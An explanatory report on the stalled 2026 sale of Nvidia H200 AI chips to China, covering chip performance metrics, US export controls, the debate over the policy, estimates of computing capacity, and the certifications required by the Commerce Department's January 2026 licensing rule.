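# The stalled sale of Nvidia H200 chips to China in February 2026

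## The H200 chip and US export controls before December 2025

The H200 is a data-center chip for artificial intelligence, released in 2024 by Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate the training and running of large AI models. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for judging license applications. Nvidia sold none in China through the end of February. US agencies and the company disagreed over license conditions, Chinese companies held back their orders, and the Chinese government limited imports. Some deliveries followed later in the year, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

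Several features of the stalled H200 sale had already appeared in 2025, when Nvidia tried to sell China a weaker chip, the H20. Understanding either case requires knowing roughly what these chips do and how US law measures them.

### What the chip does

An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting those numbers using large amounts of data, and inference means using the finished model to answer a question or write a text. Both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) such as the H200 performs many thousands of these at the same time. Developers connect thousands of these chips into clusters.

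A chip's usefulness depends on its memory as well as its computing speed, because the chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, which is the rate at which data can move between memory and processor.

A rough calculation shows why the bandwidth matters. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read all the model's parameters for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the chip can read in about 15 milliseconds at 4.8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for that token, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time, so a chip with twice the computing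 speed and the same memory would write hardly any faster.

Operators reduce this problem by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters can be used for all of them. Each user's conversation takes extra memory, so the chip's 141 gigabytes help. Computing speed is the main limit when the chip processes a user's question, because it can process all the tokens at once. It is usually the main limit in training too.

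The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one older than the Blackwell chips that US companies were buying in 2025. It has the same computing speed as the earlier H100, with more and faster memory. Old is relative, though. In December 2025, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in the world still ran mainly on Hopper chips. (IFP is the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and its analysis was critical of the sale.)

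### Total processing performance

US export controls rest mainly on a measure of computing speed called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

One multiplication with its addition counts as two operations, as is usual on data sheets. The measure includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result for both.

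Nvidia's table lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which half of certain numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. TPP uses the ordinary, "dense" rate, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion (SemiAnalysis, *NVIDIA H200 SXM*). Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, which matches the number in Cao's *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei*. For the H20, Tom's Hardware took a rate of 296 trillion from a reseller's listing, and IFP uses the same figure. The H20's TPP is then 296 × 8 = 2,368.

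| | H200 | H20 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, dense (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 | 6.7 times |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 6.7 times |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 141 | 96 | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 times |

News reports mostly used a smaller number. Reuters' account of Trump's announcement, published by RTÉ as *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, called the H200 "almost six times as powerful" as the H20 and credited IFP. IFP had written "almost 6x" without showing the calculation, but the speeds in its own appendix give 6.7. My best guess is that IFP made the common mistake of confusing "times as fast" with "times faster", since a chip 6.7 times as fast is 5.7 times faster. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote "over six times"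 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The "13x" in TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) is too high by a factor of two because it compares the H200's sparse rate with the H20's dense one.

The H20's memory is only a little slower than the H200's, so these multiples don't apply to it. The H20 would take 17.5 milliseconds to read the 70-gigabyte model above once, compared with 15 for the H200. The H200 was therefore a very large improvement over the H20 for a Chinese company that wanted to train models, but it could be quite a modest one for a company that mainly wanted to run them, depending on the workload.

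### Export licenses and the controls of 2022 and 2023

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations that determine which commercial goods need a license, and it decides on applications after consulting other departments. It can approve an application, refuse it, return it without action, or approve it with conditions that bind the exporter and, through the exporter, the buyer. A license does not require either party to complete the sale. The law requires BIS to keep most information about individual applications confidential, so the public usually learns about them from companies, leaks or congressional testimony.

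BIS reviews an application under the policy that applies to the item and the destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. They can still refuse, attach conditions that the exporter finds unworkable, or take a long time to decide.

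BIS first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. Its stated military concern was that models trained on such chips could help design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and extend surveillance. McGuire summarizes the effect as a ban on any chip equal to or better than Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The limits also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, variants for China with slower links.

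In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the limits after finding that chips outside them could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. It dropped the test of chip-to-chip links. The strictest control now covered data-center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area) of at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips. A lower tier covered somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for those of moderate density and 1,600 for denser ones. Exporters could ship these after notifying BIS if the government did not object within 25 days. Applications to export chips in the strictest tier to China faced a presumption of denial.

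The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so it was off limits to China from the day it came out. IFP's statement that it exceeds the threshold "by almost 10x" and McGuire's "nine times" make sense if measured from 1,600, the lowest TPP at which any of these controls could apply. Commerce's January 2026 rule set different thresholds for case-by-case review.

Nvidia designed the H20 around the 2023 limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* described the new China chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. Nvidia had reduced the processing performance that the limits measured but kept the memory bandwidth, which was not restricted. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would run language models over 20 percent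 faster than the H100, which the US government had banned from China.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The published limits on total processing performance (TPP) did not change. Nvidia had built the H20 only for the Chinese market, and that quarter it took a $4.5 billion charge for its large stocks of the chip and its commitments to buy more from suppliers.

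*Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reports that in late July the administration signaled it might lift the ban on H20 sales as part of a trade truce with Beijing. In August it said it wanted 15 percent of the revenue in return. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts on August 27 that the government had expressed an expectation of receiving the money but "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement." The company warned in a filing that any such request might expose it to litigation and favor competitors who did not have to pay. The worry about litigation was reasonable, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

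By then a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had their licenses. Nvidia still reported no H20 sales to China for the quarter that ended on July 27, according to *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* (Paoli, 2025), but this alone proves little because the policy changed at about the time the quarter ended. Kress had said that Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues eased, though the company left those sales out of its forecast. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on November 19, she reported H20 sales of about $50 million, one fortieth of the low end of that range. She said that sizable orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China for the next quarter.

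Beijing's policy mattered at least as much as Washington's. In July China's cyberspace regulator said the H20 might have "backdoor" security risks, meaning hidden means of access or control. Nvidia denied this. The suspicion had some basis in American debate over whether to build tracking or shut-off functions into chips to counter smuggling. Gordon notes that Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* reported in August that Chinese officials were pressing companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Accounts differ on how far this went. IFP writes that regulators banned imports of the H20 and another reduced-performance chip, the RTX 6000D, while the sources in a story carried by RTÉ said only that officials had cautioned companies against them.

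Beijing's motive for refusing the H20 is also disputed. It may have wanted to support domestic chipmakers, since every H20 that a Chinese company did not buy left room for an order to Huawei or another Chinese supplier. McGuire thinks the refusal was far more likely a ploy to obtain better chips, because Chinese production fell so far short of demand that any American chip would have helped. Trump's approval of the H200 a few weeks after Nvidia's November call is consistent with that explanation, and Beijing's response to the better chip would be a test of it.

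It is hard to say exactly how much each side was to blame for the lack of H20 sales. Washington had issued only a few licenses and left its 15 percent share unresolved, which gave Nvidia a reason for caution. Nvidia also had an interest in stressing that the H20 was losing ground to Chinese rivals, because it wanted permission to sell stronger chips. But Kress described a lack of orders, and a shortage of licenses does not by itself explain why customers stopped asking for the chip. IFP puts H20 sales across Nvidia's first two fiscal quarters of 2025 at $5.25 billion, most of it from before the April license requirement. Permission from Washington had thus already failed once to produce sales, even for a chip that Chinese companies had been buying in quantity only months earlier.

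## Trump's decision of December 2025 and the arguments over it

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China, and other Countries", and that President Xi Jinping had "responded positively" (Trump, 2025, *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*). The post put the US government's share at "$25%". A White House official confirmed that Trump meant 25 percent, up from the 15 percent that the administration had wanted from H20 sales, according to ARY News's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers. Nvidia still could not sell China its Blackwell chips or the Rubin generation due after them.

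Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market and overwhelming Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Allowing H200 sales was a middle course. The White House also hoped the chip was good enough for Beijing to let in after turning away the H20, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*.

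Trump did not say how many chips could be sold, what would make a customer acceptable, or how the government could legally collect its share (in January it settled on an import tariff). He gave no conditions beyond a phrase about "strong National Security", and wrote that the Commerce Department was finalizing the details.

It was also unclear whether China would take the chips. Five days before Trump's decision, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said he was unsure whether it would (Bloomberg, *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips*, 2025). On December 12 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said in a Bloomberg interview that China was "rejecting our chips", relying on a *Financial Times* report that Beijing would make buyers justify their purchases. Beijing had not yet publicly accepted or refused the H200, according to a Bloomberg article republished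 by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

### The case for the sales

In the same interview, Sacks gave the main argument, which was that the United States could take market share from Huawei by selling China "lagging" chips while keeping the best ones for its own companies. He had made much the same case for H20 sales in July, in Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

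The argument is about software as much as chips. Most AI developers build their models with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its own processors, and moving that work to Huawei's chips takes time and good engineers. A Chinese company that can keep buying from Nvidia has little reason to switch. Huawei then loses revenue and the demanding customers who would have found the faults in its software. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips to China* that officials planned to keep licensing chips about 18 months behind the best so that Chinese buyers would stay "hooked".

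Nvidia stressed the business it was losing. Huang put China's data-center market at $50 billion for 2025, though Bloomberg's analysts thought the H200 might bring in $10 billion a year if Beijing allowed the sales. The US government's 25% share of that would be $2.5 billion. Nvidia said export controls had strengthened foreign competitors, and in January it accused the administration's critics of unintentionally helping those competitors, according to Butler's *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China*. When BIS issued its rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that permitting the sales under controls would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

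This approach had a precedent. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in a passage that Albergotti quotes that the United States had for decades managed technology exports on a "Sliding Scale". It kept its lead in the most advanced technology without giving other countries a reason to develop alternatives, and export revenue paid for American companies' research.

### Dependence and Huawei

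Opponents came from both parties. Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure" in a statement from Senator Bennet's office. At a House hearing on January 14, 2026, the conservative economist Oren Cass opened by telling the committee that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security, in words he then admitted copying from the Trump administration.

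Two former deputy national security advisers testified at the same hearing, and both rejected the idea that China would stay dependent. Pottinger (2026), who served in Trump's first term, quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*. Wei had said a week earlier that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Finer (2026), who served under Biden, wrote in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* that he knew of no evidence that China meant to slow its push to make its own chips, even if it could buy better American ones.

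IFP's economic objection was that Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, so Huawei will sell every chip it can produce whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Imported H200s therefore add to China's total supply without taking sales from Huawei. Beijing can also order state-linked buyers to choose domestic chips.

That answers the claim about Huawei's revenue well, but it is weaker against the claim about software. IFP concedes in a footnote that a complete ban could push China's best developers onto Huawei's chips, where their work would improve its software. It thinks this is happening anyway, because Beijing had already made the AI company DeepSeek work with Huawei, which led to a failed training run. Administration officials also replied by asking why Beijing would want to limit H200 imports if they did nothing to weaken the drive for Chinese chips. Beijing may have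 been bargaining. Michael Horowitz, one of three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, warned that China might hold out for Blackwell.

Huawei's sales figures could settle part of the dispute. If Huawei still sold everything it made after large numbers of H200s arrived, the revenue argument would be wrong. If it built up unsold stock or had to cut prices, that would support Sacks. The main test of the software argument would be whether Chinese developers who had begun moving to Huawei's chips went back to CUDA.

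The administration's arguments are also in tension. Officials told Albergotti that too few H200s would reach China to make its companies a serious threat to American cloud providers. But a volume that small would probably not take many customers from Huawei. Sales large enough to keep China's industry dependent on American chips would also add a great deal to its computing power.

### How strong Huawei already was

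Part of the disagreement was about the facts. According to Bloomberg's source, Trump approved the H200 after concluding that the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Officials had looked at Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips. They also used estimates that Huawei would increase its output of the 910C to "a few million" in 2026.

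John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, disputed this in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 12. He wrote that Huawei's system matches Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips, and that China is short of chips. He added that TechInsights had found parts made by TSMC in Taiwan and by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea inside the 910C, so Huawei's past output was a poor guide to what Chinese factories could do alone. McGuire calculated that even on very generous assumptions Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by the end of 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable systems from Nvidia.

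The critics have the stronger argument, because a country's computing power depends on how many such systems it can build. The weakness in their argument is that nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers knows the production figures well. Published estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips.

### How much computing power the H200 would add

A think tank that opposed the sales published the most usable estimate, CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, in Washington.) It starts from the January rule, which capped exports to China at half the volume of each chip sold for use in the United States. CNAS assumed that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s worldwide, that AMD had sold enough of its MI325X chips to equal another 97,000, and that 85 percent of both had gone to American users. The ceiling for China is then:

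(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 ÷ 2 ≈ 890,000 H200s

CNAS compared this with what Chinese factories might make in 2026, which it estimated as the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. It averaged a SemiAnalysis forecast of 300,000 Ascend 910Cs with a Bloomberg forecast of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D, and converted them to H200s by total processing performance (TPP). IFP puts the H200's processing power 32 percent above the 910C's, so a 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H200. CNAS treats the 910D as roughly equal to an H100, which has the same TPP as an H200, so a 910D counts as one H200. With these ratios, the forecasts come to 227,000 and 555,000 H200s, and their average matches CNAS's figure.

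At the ceiling, then, imports would be 2.3 times China's own production for the year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives a similar figure for the same number of chips, an increase of over 250 percent. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.)

The result depends heavily on the number of chips sold and the forecast of Chinese production. The table shows the CNAS estimate reworked for sales of 250,000 chips and of 3 million, the volume McGuire considered. It also compares each volume with two higher production forecasts. One is McGuire's high case of 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, which equal at most 1.5 million H200s because none would be faster than a 910C. The other is the administration's "few million" 910Cs, taken here as 3 million, which equal about 2.3 million H200s.

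| China's own production in 2026, in H200s | 250,000 H200s add | 890,000 H200s add | 3 million H200s add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390,000 (CNAS) | 64% | 228% | 770% |
| 1.5 million (McGuire's high case) | 17% | 59% | 200% |
| 2.3 million (3 million 910Cs) | 11% | 39% | 130% |

If the administration is right about Huawei, a few hundred thousand H200s would hardly matter, but if CNAS is right, they would raise China's new computing power by nearly two thirds. The 200 percent in the middle row agrees with McGuire's statement for the Council on Foreign Relations that 3 million H200s would "at least triple" what China could add in a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the most important question was whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand chips or several million.

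IFP estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get at least 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. By a rough calculation using this estimate and the CNAS figure for Chinese production, selling China 250,000 H200s would reduce the American lead to about 13 times, selling 890,000 would reduce it to 6.4 times, and selling 3 million would reduce it to 2.4 times. IFP's own estimates for unlimited sales ranged from 1.2 to 6.7 times. The higher figure assumes that American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support and Hopper chips do not.

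These figures compare one year's new chips by their rated performance, which may understate the H200's practical value. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C did only 60 percent of the work of an H100. Using 0.6 instead of 0.76 lowers the CNAS figure for Chinese production to about 320,000. But Chinese companies could already rent American chips from cloud providers, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that owning H200s might replace some of that renting. The net gain would then be smaller than the number of chips shipped.

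IAPS estimated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as the American company xAI had at its Colossus 2 data center in March 2026. Executives at American AI companies worried more about foreign markets. They told Albergotti that Chinese firms might build data centers around the world and undercut American prices.

The administration's best reply is that it controlled the number of chips sold, since BIS could license a tenth of the 890,000 ceiling and stop. CNAS itself accepts that if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will grow, although China would still be better off than without the chips. But Trump had announced no limit, and the 25 percent payment gave the government a reason to approve more sales. The Office of Representative Amo, a Democrat, called this a "perverse incentive". The number of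 chips delivered would show who had judged the policy better, and it is much easier to observe than software dependence.

### Military use

Pottinger said the H200 would help China's military in fields including nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and biological warfare. The evidence linking Chinese AI companies to the military is fairly good. IAPS cites dozens of procurement notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which looked at organizations that had won several AI contracts from the PLA and found that nearly three quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

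Nvidia's spokesman answered that its chips are "not weapons", and the administration said it would sell only to approved commercial buyers. Approving the buyer is a weak safeguard if the buyer then sells its models to the army, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services. A better reply is that the PLA's procurement notices sought tools based on models that DeepSeek had already built without legal access to the H200. Running a finished model for military staff takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and Beijing could reserve domestic chips for this. Keeping the H200 out would therefore hurt the military mainly by making the next Chinese models worse, so the argument again depends on the number of chips. Large simulations and models trained by the military itself are exceptions.

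Some China hawks saw the decision's impact as more limited, according to Taiwan News. They included James Mulvenon, whose report helped persuade the first Trump administration to sanction the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

Inspections could show whether the army or its contractors were using H200s directly, but IAPS considers it nearly impossible to verify users once the chips are in China. Nvidia has developed software that reports which country a chip is in, but Tang and Tran write that it appears to work only on Blackwell chips. Early versions of such technology are accurate only to a few hundred miles, so they would do little to distinguish an Alibaba data center from a military one. Procurement records are probably the best evidence, particularly if they showed the PLA buying models that Chinese companies could have trained only on imported chips.

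### Competition for factory capacity

Every H200 made for China uses manufacturing capacity that could have gone to other chips. TSMC makes the processors for both Hopper and Blackwell chips, and both need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips), which was sold out for 2026. IFP examined this problem in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (March 2026) and reached different conclusions for chips already in stock and chips still to be made.

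It found little public evidence of harm from selling existing stock. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its sales of Hopper chips outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, the stock was worth about $19 billion. The argument that American industry would gain is most convincing for this stock, since Nvidia had few other buyers at that price.

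Making new H200s, by contrast, would use memory that could go into B200s, which are Blackwell chips. An H200 carries six memory stacks and a B200 carries eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and an H200 performs 1,979 trillion. American customers would therefore give up 1.7 times as much processing power as China would gain (0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979).

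This assumes that memory makers cannot expand output, and that Nvidia would otherwise have used the stacks for B200s sold to Americans. Both assumptions were plausible in early 2026. The January rule required exporters to certify that sales to China would not reduce American supply, which should have limited the harm if BIS enforced it. IFP recommended that BIS demand Nvidia's private order books and prices, because even one American customer who was willing to pay the Chinese price but couldn't get the chips would show that exports were diverting them. In early March 2026, while Nvidia waited for Beijing to approve imports, it reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its Rubin chips for American customers, which is some evidence that sales to China compete with American supply.

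## What the Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 required

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on January 13, 2026, five weeks after Trump's announcement, and it took effect on January 15. Officials would judge applications to sell the H200 and similar chips in China and Macau case by case if the exporter supplied nine certifications. Without them, the old presumption of denial still applied.

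The document has a preamble, in which BIS explains the rule, and then the regulation, which is the binding text. The two don't always match, and some of the differences affect which chips could go to China and how many.

### Which chips qualified

A chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the kind of memory these chips use. The 2023 controls did not limit memory bandwidth.

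| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the rule | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 is about a quarter below each limit. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the limit on processing performance, so BIS presumably chose 21,000 so that it would qualify. The B200 exceeds both limits. A chip has to be below both to qualify, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* puts "or" between them. With "or", a chip with twice the H200's computing speed and the same memory would have qualified.

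The preamble also restricts the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. That would prevent Nvidia from designing a new chip just under the limits, as it had done with the H20. But the regulation itself contains no such cutoff date. Its cap on exports, set at half of American sales, partly serves the same purpose, because a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero. Nvidia could get around that by selling a new chip in the United States first.

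### What the certifications earned

An applicant that met every condition qualified only for case-by-case review. BIS and the other departments that review applications could still refuse or add conditions. When they drafted a license for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, they added conditions with stricter wording on customer checks than the rule contains.

Officials could also be more lenient than the rule. An application that exceeds the cap faces a presumption of denial rather than a ban, and BIS can rewrite the policy at any time. CNAS therefore regarded the rule more as a statement of current policy than as a real constraint. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report by The Information that Under Secretary Kessler pushed BIS staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. If that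 is right, the written conditions are a poor guide to how strictly officials reviewed applications.

An exporter could qualify for case-by-case review by committing to submit its certifications before export, even if they weren't ready when it applied. BIS could therefore issue a license before the exporter had collected the details from its Chinese customer, and the exporter would be unable to ship until it had submitted the certifications.

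BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the certifications by any methods it thought appropriate. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the bureau's budget for the year was to include at least $10 million for enforcing the end-use and end-user restrictions on advanced chips.

### American supply and the 50 percent cap

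The first three certifications concern the American market, and the exporter has most of the information in its own records. Under (i), it tells BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there, lists the chip's specifications, and explains any changes since launch. BIS can compare the specifications with published data sheets. The number of units is harder to check because Nvidia sells many chips through server makers, whose customers may install them in another country. BIS would need Nvidia's sales records and probably some of its customers' records.

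Certification (ii) is the most demanding if BIS takes it literally. The exporter must show that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would cause "any delay" to an American order, allowing for normal lead times. The certification covers American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so a late Blackwell delivery could hold up H200 exports. The exporter must also certify that production for China will not take capacity from American users at foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

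CNAS doubted that an exporter could credibly promise this in early 2026. TSMC's chief executive had called its advanced capacity "about three times short" of demand, and the memory maker Micron could supply only half to two thirds of what its main customers wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that faithful enforcement would probably block most or all exports. That seems too strong for the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock, since those needed no new factory capacity, but it is more plausible for chips that TSMC had yet to make.

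To check the promise, BIS would have to see Nvidia's order books and TSMC's production plans. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that an American customer whose order is late has a reason to complain to BIS, but a foundry has no reason to report how it divides its capacity. The wording on capacity also leaves out memory, which comes from specialized manufacturers rather than foundries, so a memory shortage would count only if it delayed an American order.

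Certification (iii) contains the cap. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States, counting from the chip's launch to the date of the application. The CNAS ceiling of 890,000 included AMD's chips. For the H200 alone, the same estimates of total sales and the American share give:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

If Nvidia had already exported 400,000 H200s to China, its next application could cover at most 450,000. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed higher American sales and put the ceiling at about 1 million, half of what Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

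New American sales raise the ceiling, but probably not by much. IAPS expected the ceiling to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, which would require American sales of 300,000 a quarter. According to IFP's figures, Nvidia sold only 23,000 Hopper chips outside China in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of these were H200s for American users, they would have raised the ceiling by 11,500. AMD's sales were far too small to make up the difference.

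The preamble states the cap in "shipments" and the regulation states it in aggregate TPP, but the two probably set the same limit. They are equivalent for a single version of the chip, since half the chips have half the processing performance. They could differ if Nvidia exported a different version from the one Americans bought. Nvidia also lists a slower H200 NVL, with a TPP of 13,364. If all the American sales were of the SXM version described so far and all the exports were NVL chips, the ceiling would be 850,000 by number of chips but about 1,007,000 by TPP. However, the regulation identifies chips by their specifications, so BIS would probably treat the two versions as separate products with separate caps.

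It matters more whether the cap applies to all exports together or to each license. In *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, the lawyers Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) describe it as a limit on chips exported "under the license". On that reading, ten licenses could each allow exports equal to half of American sales. But those words are not in the regulation, and the preamble refers to "aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau", so the better reading is that the cap applies to all exports together. BIS could track that total fairly easily, because it issues the licenses and exporters file records of their shipments with the government, but it would be less sure of the American sales on which the cap depends.

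### Who could use the chips

The next four certifications depend increasingly on information from the Chinese buyer. For (iv), the exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Companies on BIS's Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations, or under certain Treasury sanctions may not take part in the transaction. The exporter also confirms that none of these companies and no military user will have remote access to the chips over a network.

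BIS can compare a buyer's name with its lists in minutes, but it may not be able to find out who the buyer is acting for. CNAS gives the example of Sophgo, which Huawei likely used as a front to obtain nearly 3 million chips made by TSMC. BIS officers also need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

A known military connection does not always disqualify a buyer either. The Pentagon lists Tencent, one of China's largest internet and cloud companies, as a "Chinese Military Company", but certification (iv) does not refer to that list, so the listing alone would not rule Tencent out.

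Certification (v) concerns Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures, the checks a company uses to establish who its customers are. The ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the chips, describes its procedures for keeping prohibited users from gaining remote access, and the exporter passes that description to BIS. BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures in the preamble, but the regulation requires only the description. Officials can judge whether the procedures are adequate on paper but have little means of knowing whether a Chinese cloud company follows them. CNAS thought it unrealistic to expect a company like Alibaba to screen and report customers against the Communist Party's wishes.

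Under (vi), the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these places. The exporter has to get the names from the consignee or another party that knows them. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include nearly all its customers for the chips. The regulation sets no schedule for updating the list, although these customers change over time.

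It is also unclear who counts as a remote user. The regulation refers to customers of "Infrastructure-as-a-Service", which normally means renting computing power. The preamble includes "AI model training and inference" in the term, which might extend it to a company that only sends questions to a model running on the chips. BIS can compare the names it receives with its blacklists, but it would need another source to notice missing names.

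BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate very likely excludes the time a cloud company would need to list its customers.

Certification (vii) applies when the consignee or an end user rents out computing power. The exporter must verify, through the consignee if necessary, that the cloud company and its customers will obey the restrictions in (iv). They must also promise not to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to users not disclosed on the license, unless BIS authorizes it, and not to give military or blacklisted users remote access to such a model. Weights are a model's learned parameters, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

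This could seriously restrict Chinese developers such as DeepSeek that publish their models for anyone to download. A developer that rented H200s, trained a model on them and published it would be transferring the weights to an unlimited number of undisclosed users. But a developer that bought H200s and used them only for its own models would not be renting out computing power, so (vii) would apparently not apply. The ban on military use in (iv) would still apply, but it would do little to stop the military from downloading the published model. This gap is significant because the military's procurement notices had sought tools based on DeepSeek's published models.

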